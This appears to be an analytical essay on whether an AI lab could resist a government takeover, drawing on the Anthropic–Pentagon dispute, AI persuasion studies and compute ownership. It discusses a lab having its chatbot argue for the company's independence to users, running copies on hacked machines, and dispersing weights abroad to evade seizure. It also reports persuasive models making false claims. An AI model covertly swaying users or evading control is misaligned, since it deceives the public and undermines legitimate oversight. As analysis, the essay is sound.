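The rocket company SpaceX was in a stronger position when its chief executive, Elon Musk, fell out with Trump in June 2025. Trump suggested that cancelling Musk's government contracts would be the easiest way to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately, then withdrew the threat within hours, as Reuters and other major outlets reported. Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative,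 Starliner, had thruster failures on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned without its crew, who later came home on a Dragon.

The administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which it could cancel. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. A new crewed spacecraft takes years to build and certify, so SpaceX could keep most of its business even if it behaved badly and failed to persuade officials. By contrast, at least three other companies could offer a product similar to Anthropic's within months.

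However, Musk's threat also made SpaceX's customers look harder for alternatives. The Washington Post reported within days that NASA and Pentagon officials were urging competitors to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft. Hold-up is most effective before the other side starts preparing for it, and an open threat is likely to prompt those preparations.

The SpaceX case also concerned cancellation rather than a takeover. A government that takes over a supplier hopes to keep the service it would lose by cancelling the contract. If officials can't do without a system and no longer trust its owner, they have a reason to take control of it, provided they think they can keep it running.

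### From dependence to bargaining power

Relying on Anthropic made officials want a right to override the company, though labs might have expected reliance to make them more accommodating. Michael testified that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in military operations beyond its usage terms. But officials who imagined making that call during an attack had reason to insist on a contract that removed the need for it, especially as the system became more important to them.

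Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. Hegseth's original announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have covered the big cloud companies that supply its computing power. But the formal letter affected only work done directly for Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The Washington court still judged that the balance favoured the state when it refused to suspend the designation in April. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's access to vital AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic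 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic's most important weakness was probably that it had close rivals. The Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements of the same size as Anthropic's in the summer of 2025, so it did not have to start from nothing. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but their employers continued to supply the Pentagon.

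Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and that it now wanted several. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that even small defence start-ups were getting calls from generals soon after the break. Buying from several suppliers costs more, since an agency has to connect, test and secure each model separately. But the agency can then move work to a model that is already running, which might cut replacement time from months to days.

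This remedy works only while the suppliers' models are roughly equal. If one lab pulls far ahead, a government with contracts for four models has only one that can do the most demanding work. Michael pointed out that the leader in AI changes every month or even every week. For now that helps the government, because no lab stays ahead long enough for agencies to build their work around abilities that only its model has. Automated AI research could end this pattern.

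### When dependence could protect a lab

Dependence would protect a lab from a late takeover only if the government needed something from it that no other supplier could adequately provide in time. If a hostile state were using AI to attack American power grids and hospitals, and only one lab's model could find and repair the flaws fast enough, the president might well accept the lab's conditions until the emergency was over. Replacing the model within seven months would not help if the damage came in the first week.

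The lab would also need to be able to withhold the service. Anthropic could not, because it had no control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. A government that has its own copies can keep using them, so the lab's leverage comes mainly from its next model. That leverage is weak when the new model is only slightly better than the old one. If AI were improving so fast that a six-month-old model could not defend a network against current attacks, refusing to deliver a new model would be almost as serious as switching off the old one.

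A lab that used this power openly would take a large risk. Threatening to leave hospitals undefended would convince many officials that no private company should control such a system, and it could turn the lab's own staff against its leaders. The lab would do better to keep its service excellent and never mention withdrawing it, so that officials kept postponing the decision on whether to take over the lab.

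Dependence protects the lab only until the government finds a substitute or learns to run the system without the lab's help, so it is more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent one. But the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a delay that long could matter a great deal to a lab whose AI was improving quickly.

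## Lobbying and persuasion with advanced AI

A takeover would harm a government that depends on the lab, but the lab could also try to persuade officials not to order one. If it could change what they believe about the harms and benefits of a takeover, it might never have to resist one.

A lab that wants to avoid a takeover could hire lobbyists and pay for election campaigns, as companies in other industries do. It could also have its AI draft legal arguments and plan political strategy. It could use AI to change the minds of millions of voters, in the hope that politicians will follow them. Or it could focus on the few people who would make the decision, meaning the president, some cabinet members and advisers, and perhaps the leaders of Congress.

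Lobbying and campaign spending have a long record. Researchers have also tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of ordinary people, but the large experiments did not include senior officials. Much less is known about AI-written strategy.

### How defence contractors protect themselves

Arms makers have long faced the risk that the government, their main customer, will take their profits or property. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, writes that they have been fairly successful at reducing it. They spend heavily on lobbying, hire former officials, and spread their factories across key political districts. Members of Congress from those districts have a reason to defend the companies that employ their voters.

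Bostrom thinks AI companies could try the same but may be more politically vulnerable. If AI brings them enormous profits or makes them central to national security, they will be a tempting political target. They also employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for destroying jobs elsewhere. He expects a lab could prevent an outright shutdown by warning about Chinese competition, but would need broader support to stay independent for long. This is one reason he favours wide share ownership.

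The warning about China could also backfire in a late takeover. It is a good argument against closing a lab, but Aschenbrenner's case for a government project starts from the same rivalry, so it is a poor argument against taking the lab over. The more a lab insists that its AI will decide the contest with China, the harder it is to explain why a private company should control that AI.

Defense contractors have mainly protected their ownership and profits. Bostrom points out that the US government already has a great deal of control over them. It is their main buyer, decides who gets security clearance and what foreigners may see, and stations its own staff at their plants. A lab that lobbied as well as Lockheed Martin might keep its shareholders happy but still lose the final say over its best models.

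### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors made their first big attempt to influence US elections in 2026. They worked mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of the spending.

The super PAC network Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Another network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

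Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own.

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sledge traces their approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate it and reward those who did not. A large enough fund might discourage politicians from opposing the industry even if the money is never spent.

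The AI industry's two opposing networks tried this when Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat was likely to go to a supporter of regulation either way.

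Fortune (2026) concluded after that primary that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections. The companies then became more cautious. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. In the most expensive of these, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

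AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But those Republicans may have lost more because of their party's difficulties than because of their donors. Money spent in safe seats can also earn the goodwill of people who are certain to be in Congress, which would not show up in election results.

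Some of the advertising avoided AI almost entirely. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. A Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 to air it, and Gober won his primary. A super PAC can help elect a friendly politician this way, but it does not persuade voters that AI companies should be left alone.

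For a lab facing a takeover, the division within the industry may matter more than the results. If the government moved against one lab, the others would have little reason to spend money defending it, and some would expect to gain its customers. OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. A plan to take over every lab at once would be more likely to unite them. Election money works over cycles of two years or more, while a president might decide on a takeover in weeks. A second-term president also cannot run again.

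### AI-written strategy

A lab threatened with a takeover could use its AI to resist politically and legally. The AI might look for weaknesses in the takeover order, draft lawsuits and amendments, and work out which concessions could win over which committee members.

AI can do some of this work. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had an early OpenAI model pick out the bills that mattered to a company and write letters asking the sponsors for changes. The model was better at picking out bills than a baseline that called every bill irrelevant, but the test did not measure whether the letters would change a legislator's mind. Today's models write far better. Decker reports in *Who Uses AI in Congress?* that about 3 percent of floor speeches in the current Congress, and 26 percent of the written remarks that members add to the record, were largely written by AI.

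However, those figures only show that politicians find AI convenient for routine text. A large company can already afford excellent lawyers and lobbyists. It usually lacks time with the president and prompt court hearings, and better drafting would not provide either. The lab would have a larger advantage if its AI could find legal or political moves that the best human strategists would miss, and if the government had no comparable AI to help it respond. Forethought expects much more advanced systems to have this strategic ability, but the government could reduce the lab's advantage by using a rival lab's model.

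### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence on persuading voters is much better. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and several large experiments have tested what happens when a chatbot argues for a political position.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest study of AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to argue for a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI.

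Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In Canada, participants who talked to a candidate's chatbot were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than those who talked to the opponent's chatbot. In the United States, the difference was 2 to 3 points. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the larger of the two US effects on the opinions of voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate was still about four times the effect of traditional political advertisements.

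*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate test with 18 canvassers, AI raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as the canvassers did, although each participant had only £1 to give.

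The effects fade, as the table shows. The figures are points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues: over 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | 1.5 to 3.9 among opposing voters in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after one month in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: 76,977 UK adults, 19 models | 9.4 on average | 36 to 42 percent after one month, for one of the models |
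| Hackenburg and colleagues: AI against human experts, 2,782 people surveyed again | 12.9 for AI, 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 for AI after 5 to 10 months, nothing detectable for human persuaders |

The one-month figure for the US election comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). An effect that lasts a month could be enough in an election campaign or a brief political crisis. To keep the public on its side for a year, a lab would probably have to keep talking to people. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations build on each other or lose their effect.

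### More claims, and more false ones

Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information. In the UK experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. In Canada, a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his vote share among participants by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them.

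Speed also helps AI persuade people. The AI replied in under a second with messages of 294 words, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Training also affects how persuasive a model is. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. A lab with the world's best AI might therefore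 have only a modest lead in persuasion, because its rivals and its government could train cheaper models to argue the other side.

Much of the extra information was wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 percent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 percent when told to use as many facts as it could. A model told to do this may run out of true things to add. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI built to be as persuasive as possible would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The errors themselves did not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing.

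In the experiment with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A newspaper or a congressional committee would have more time to check, and if they caught a lab misleading the public about a government takeover of the lab, it would lose much of its credibility.

### From opinions to action

A lab would need people who agree with it to act, for example by calling their representatives, signing petitions or protesting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. They ran two studies, with 14,779 UK adults and eight petitions in total. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

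The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving people a lot of information was an effective way to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. A lab with loyal users might therefore mobilise them quickly, even if it could not win over its critics. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and members of Congress are used to organised campaigns.

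All these participants agreed to take part in a study and received payment. Outside an experiment, most people would not spend 10 minutes discussing a company's legal troubles with a chatbot. If a lab reached one adult in ten and moved each by 12.9 points, the effect in the table, average opinion would move by 1.3 points. After several months, 0.2 points of that shift would remain if the effect faded as it did in the experiment.

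A lab with a popular chatbot can get round this problem because people already use it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A lab could have its model defend the company's independence whenever a user asked about politics. This could reach far more people than an advertising campaign, but it would be hard to hide from millions of users, and rivals and journalists would have good reason to publicise it.

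### Public hostility

The 2026 results suggest that it would be hard to rally voters behind an AI company. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. An arm of Leading the Future promoted data centres, but it began running advertisements only in mid-October, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's project tracking the industry's political spending.

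These votes are only indirect evidence about AI persuasion. There is no sign that the industry sent chatbots to argue with residents, and people may be harder to persuade about a building in their own town than about a policy they have barely considered. But the companies that make the most persuasive AI, and their investors, had a great deal at stake and still lost nearly all of the votes. The industry has not turned whatever persuasive ability its models show in experiments into public support.

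The ballots also suggest that AI companies would struggle to copy the contractors' method of spreading factories across districts. Data centres are their closest equivalent, and if a town has voted to keep one out, its representative has little reason to defend the owner.

Public hostility to AI companies can help politicians who oppose the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his race for the Utah state Senate after months of attacking AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. A president who took over an unpopular lab might also gain votes. But people who distrust AI companies may not want the government to control the technology either, so a lab could still find allies by warning about state surveillance.

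### Persuading the people who would decide

A lab might not need to persuade the public if it could persuade the president. The experiments are weak evidence of whether it could. Participants mostly discussed issues in which they had no stake, and they had no advisers briefing them. A president would also hear from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and rival companies, and could have staff check every claim the lab made. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

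Average effects are also poor predictors of how one person will respond. If opinion in a group moves by 10 points, everyone may have shifted a little, or a tenth of the group may have gone from complete opposition to complete support. Either result can help an election campaign, but a lab would need to change the mind of a particular president, and even a 10-point shift might not change the president's decision.

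The lab's AI might also not get a hearing. Senior officials choose whom they talk to, and they would know that the model belonged to the company under threat. A chatbot is less persuasive when people are warned that it may be biased, though it still has some effect. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not outdo people the audience already knows and trusts. A defence secretary who has worked with the president for years has that advantage.

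The lab could instead have its AI coach the chief executive before a meeting. The debaters tried something similar, practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Eight hours of this improved their results by only 1 point, which may have been chance. But they were already experts and were chatting with strangers by text, so the result may not apply to a negotiation between people who can offer each other something.

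Officials might also consult AI without anyone trying to persuade them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people used an AI model's advice to make decisions on matters such as investments and public policy. Although the model framed its advice to suit each person's existing inclinations, it drew their decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If most of a government's advisers used the same model, their views might converge in the same way, and a lab that could secretly influence the model's advice might influence all of them. An easy precaution would be to ask a competitor's model for a second opinion.

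The experiments could also underestimate what a lab might do. They used weaker models than a late takeover would involve, and mostly tested a single short conversation. Adding personal information made the AI only about 0.4 points more persuasive, but the researchers gave it little more than a participant's demographic details, political leanings and stated opinion. A lab could study years of an official's speeches and decisions, find out which colleagues the official listens to, and approach those colleagues over several months. It could also offer what no chatbot in an experiment could, such as a job, a large donation or early access to a new model.

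The closest real case so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Talks with the White House did not get the company off the blacklist, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments in September suggest officials did not all agree.

A lab that wanted only a delay could exploit such disagreements. It could argue that the legal case needed another review or that the takeover could wait until after a summit, without having to convince anyone that private control was right. Officials who already had doubts would probably be the easiest to persuade, much as the petition experiments mainly influenced people who already supported the cause. These officials could delay a divided administration for weeks, but a president who had made up his mind could overrule or replace them.

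## Who controls the data centres, chips and power

A lab that failed to persuade officials would still need chips, buildings and electricity to run its AI. Other companies supply most of these, and some could stop the lab's models without its leaders' consent. The lab also supplies AI to banks, hospitals and software companies, and could stop their work. People call both situations "control of infrastructure", but relying on suppliers weakens a lab, while having customers rely on it might protect it.

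### Who owns the computers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing capacity from the cloud companies that own it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Labs that belong to larger companies mostly use their parent companies' machines.

| Lab | Main owners of its computing capacity in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
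| Google DeepMind | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX |

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. Even Google now rents some extra capacity. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month.

The tenants have tried to become more independent. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres but could not borrow on competitive terms, so it rented buildings and concentrated on choosing the hardware inside them, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's programme, Anthropic Direct, also consists of leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and that Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion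 in rent over five years. Separately, the Australian investor Macquarie and Singapore's state investment fund GIC are developing US data centres solely for Anthropic, which will rent those too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*.

A government that wanted to seize the data centres Anthropic uses would have to take them from other owners. In some cases the owner is a company set up only to hold the chips or the building, and financed with loans from large investors. That would complicate a seizure of the property, but officials may not need to seize it. If they took over the lab and kept paying the rent, most of the landlords would have little reason to object.

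### How quickly each supplier could stop a model

Chip makers would take the longest to affect a lab. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. A halt in deliveries would not affect a model already running, but it would limit the lab's future growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave the company with about a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

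An electricity company could act much faster. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and nobody can hide or quickly replace a supply of that size. If the grid operator disconnected a site, batteries and generators might keep it running for hours or days. But cutting the power would also shut down every other customer's computers in the building and any system the government hoped to keep.

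A cloud company can suspend one customer's account within minutes without interrupting service to others. It may also notice what a lab is doing before officials do, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, with labs, cloud companies and governments sharing control over which models are released.

Anthropic has some protection if a single supplier cuts it off. It spent years building software that moves work between different clouds and different kinds of chip, including Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's, so the remaining suppliers could take over some of the load if they had room. However, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a single Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 470,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of a little over a million in total, so losing that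 campus could have cut its compute by around two-fifths.

Spreading work across suppliers protects a lab much less from the US government than from any one supplier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all American, and officials could send orders to all four on the same day.

The cloud companies have conflicting interests in whether to side with the lab. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. They would lose money if the government destroyed the lab, but might gain customers if the government only weakened it. Anthropic has promised its suppliers between $542 billion and $567 billion in future spending, which gives them a strong reason to oppose a shutdown but a much weaker reason to oppose a takeover by a government that can pay the bills.

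A lab that lost its suppliers might look for computers elsewhere, since the leading labs still use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, while OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. A lab whose AI was far better at hacking than anyone else's might run copies on machines it had broken into. Those copies could probably do useful work for a while, but the machines' owners could switch them off once they noticed. Training a new frontier model on hacked machines would be harder, because it takes huge numbers of chips working closely together. The lab's leaders would also be fugitives from their own government.

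### Colossus and its landlord

SpaceX is the clearest example of a company that runs its AI lab on its own chips instead of renting them. It owns both the lab that makes the Grok models and the chips in its Colossus data centres, in and around Memphis, Tennessee, so no outside cloud company can cut off the lab's access. It has so much capacity that it also rents some to competitors.

Anthropic began renting the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX in May 2026. By October it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines were available. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it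 for its own models. Anthropic would have more trouble replacing SpaceX. When its monthly bill was less than half the present one, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost it $3 billion to $5 billion.

Elon Musk may not feel bound by the notice period. He wrote in May that SpaceX reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. The programmer Simon Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. In a late takeover, a rival's chief executive might be able to disable part of a lab before the government had decided what to do, or help the lab by refusing to cut it off.

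A government trying to take over SpaceXAI could not bypass the company by giving orders to a separate data centre owner. It would have to deal with SpaceX, on which it already depends for space launches. Google is in a similar position, since it owns most of what its lab needs. However, company-owned data centres are no harder to find than rented ones, and police could still close the roads to them. xAI brought in gas turbines to power the first Colossus site without waiting for a full grid connection, which made the site less dependent on the electricity company and more dependent on its gas supply.

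### Data centres abroad

A lab could try to put some of its machines abroad, where its own government's police have no authority. Bostrom recommends a version of this in his 2025 proposal for AI companies with shareholders worldwide. He wants the leading company to spread its data centres across several countries, as far as security permits, and to keep some of its intellectual property, such as model weights, overseas. Foreign holding companies could own part of the business, an arrangement that oil and mining companies use in unstable countries. Officials would be less likely to attempt a confiscation if they knew it would miss important assets.

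Spreading data centres across countries protects a lab's chips from seizure better than it protects the model's weights. If 40 percent of a lab's chips are abroad, a seizure at home gets at most 60 percent of them. But every data centre that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so a government that captures one site might get the whole model. Dispersal could still deny the government exclusive possession, because the lab would have another copy running elsewhere. That matters a great deal if officials want to stop the model or be the only ones using it, but less if they mainly want to use it themselves.

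The foreign government also gains leverage over the lab. Bostrom counts this as a benefit, since host countries could seize the local data centres as a last resort if Washington broke its promises to foreign investors. But the lab would then have to deal with two governments. It can get several countries to compete for a data centre before construction, but it cannot move the data centre once it is built. The host can then ask for cheap access to the newest model, or a copy of the weights, in return for ignoring a request from Washington.

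The host country might comply with the US request anyway. In May 2025 OpenAI announced, in coordination with the US government, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. The project needed American chips, and the United States controls their export. A country that relies on the United States for chips, and often for its defence, would take a considerable risk by sheltering an American company from an American order.

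Moving the whole company would be harder still. A new legal address in Singapore or Zurich would achieve little if the researchers and most of the computers stayed in the United States. Moving the researchers would take months, and officials would notice. The Cairo Review lists a major "offshore compute loophole" among the events that could push Washington towards firmer control, so a lab that began to move might prompt the takeover it was trying to escape. Foreign sites would protect a lab best if it had built them years earlier for ordinary commercial reasons.

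### A shared off switch

Bostrom also suggests a way for foreign governments to resist an American seizure without hosting any data centres. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and use it to sign regular messages to data centres in the United States. The machines would keep working only while they received messages from enough countries.

Suppose nine countries hold keys and the machines need messages from at least four of them to keep running. If five countries stop sending, the other four can keep the machines running. If a sixth stops, the data centres halt. So it takes two-thirds of the group to stop the machines. The members can raise or lower this threshold depending on how much power they want to give a minority.

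Under this design, unplugging the network cable makes the machines stop. Soldiers therefore couldn't defeat the switch by unplugging the cable, as they could if it waited for a "stop" message. To keep the machines running, the American government would have to obtain the missing keys or rebuild the hardware so that it no longer checked for them.

A government trying to defeat the switch would have the machines in its possession. Engineers with physical access and plenty of time might well succeed, perhaps with help from the chipmakers, so the switch is more likely to delay the use of seized hardware than to prevent it. Officials could also copy the weights to computers without a switch. Foreign governments would hold the keys, and they might use them for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as a trade dispute. It is hard to imagine Washington allowing such a system in data centres that its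 own agencies rely on, unless it did so early, as part of a treaty that gave it something in return.

### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX plans to put data centres in space, using up to a million computing satellites called Starmind. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, approved part of the plan on 25 November 2026 and put off a decision on the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes the satellites as a way to get around both the physical and the regulatory limits on data centres on the ground.

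Data centres in orbit would still be subject to the American government's authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, as the International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains. A state must also authorise and continuously supervise any private activity in space, according to Project DISCO, and the United States already licenses launches and radio frequencies. Satellites are usually compared to ships, which follow the law of the country whose flag they fly. Shipowners often choose a flag with lenient rules, and a satellite company might try the same. But SpaceX would still have its engineers, factories and main launch sites in the United States, where officials could order the engineers to switch the satellites off.

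Putting data centres in orbit would help an owner who was prepared to disobey the government. The satellites would run on solar power, and marshals couldn't enter them. The government could seize the control rooms and ground stations, jam the signals or, in an extreme case, shoot satellites down, but these steps would be slower and more alarming than having a power company cut off electricity to a data centre on the ground.

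Nobody will have data centres in orbit at a useful scale for some time. Startups have put small computing systems into orbit, and one of them, Starcloud, trained a language model there in late 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch its first Starmind satellite and until November 2040 to finish the constellation, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). It could move faster than these deadlines require. But if a late takeover came around 2030, as many forecasts imply, nearly all of the relevant computers would probably still be on the ground.

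### When other people's work runs on a lab's models

A lab that cannot protect its own supplies might still hope that its customers are too important for a government to disrupt. Some are military agencies, but many more are civilian organisations that use the same models to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. The damage from a sudden shutdown would depend on what each organisation used the AI for.

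Business software would be disrupted first. A company whose AI agents process its orders would notice within minutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so the company's contract probably wouldn't stop it from switching. But like the Pentagon, it would have to do the work of moving to another model. If everyone tried to switch at once, the remaining labs could also run out of computing capacity.

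Losing access to AI would have a different effect on finding and repairing security flaws. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. If they lost it, the flaws they had already fixed would stay fixed, so a short interruption might do little harm. A long one could be very serious, because the danger would grow over the following weeks as attackers with other AI models found new flaws and the defenders fell behind.

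How badly a shutdown would disrupt public services depends mainly on whether people could still do the work without AI. A tax office could leave forms unprocessed for a fortnight, but an ambulance service has to answer calls immediately. An office that dismissed half its clerks after adopting AI would struggle more than one that kept them and used AI to help them. Shutdowns are therefore likely to become more disruptive even if the models stop improving, as organisations get rid of the staff and older software they could have fallen back on.

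The order against Fable in June 2026 was only a mild test, because customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. Still, it suggests that officials will accept some commercial disruption when they are worried enough. Nobody has yet lost everything a frontier lab provides at once, so we don't know how much disruption that would cause.

### Shutting a lab down or keeping it running

Turning the AI off might do enormous damage, which would deter a government from doing it but may not protect the lab from a takeover. Officials can take control of the lab while banks and hospitals carry on as usual. They could replace the chief executive, put their own people in charge of releases and tell the rest of the staff to keep working.

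In the earlier invented example, the government took the lab's deal, worth 40, because a takeover attempt was worth only 30 after costs of 30. Suppose those costs include the effects of a shutdown, and a takeover that kept the systems running would cost only 10. The attempt would then be worth 50, and the government should go ahead. If officials were unsure whether they could keep the systems running, the attempt would be better than the deal only if they had a better than even chance of doing so.

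Dependence on a company can even be a reason to seize it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the American steel mills because a strike was about to close them. He left the companies' managers in place and the mills kept working. The Supreme Court ruled against him two months later, but the companies' importance had not deterred him. A government that feared a lab was about to fail, move abroad or cut off its customers might reason the same way.

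A working lab's compute would still need funding after a takeover. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. If customers left, the government would have to cover more of the bill itself. Foreign customers would be the most likely to leave, and after the Fable order, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that they would drift towards other models. But a government that spends more than $800 billion a year on defence could afford the compute for an AI it considered decisive against its enemies.

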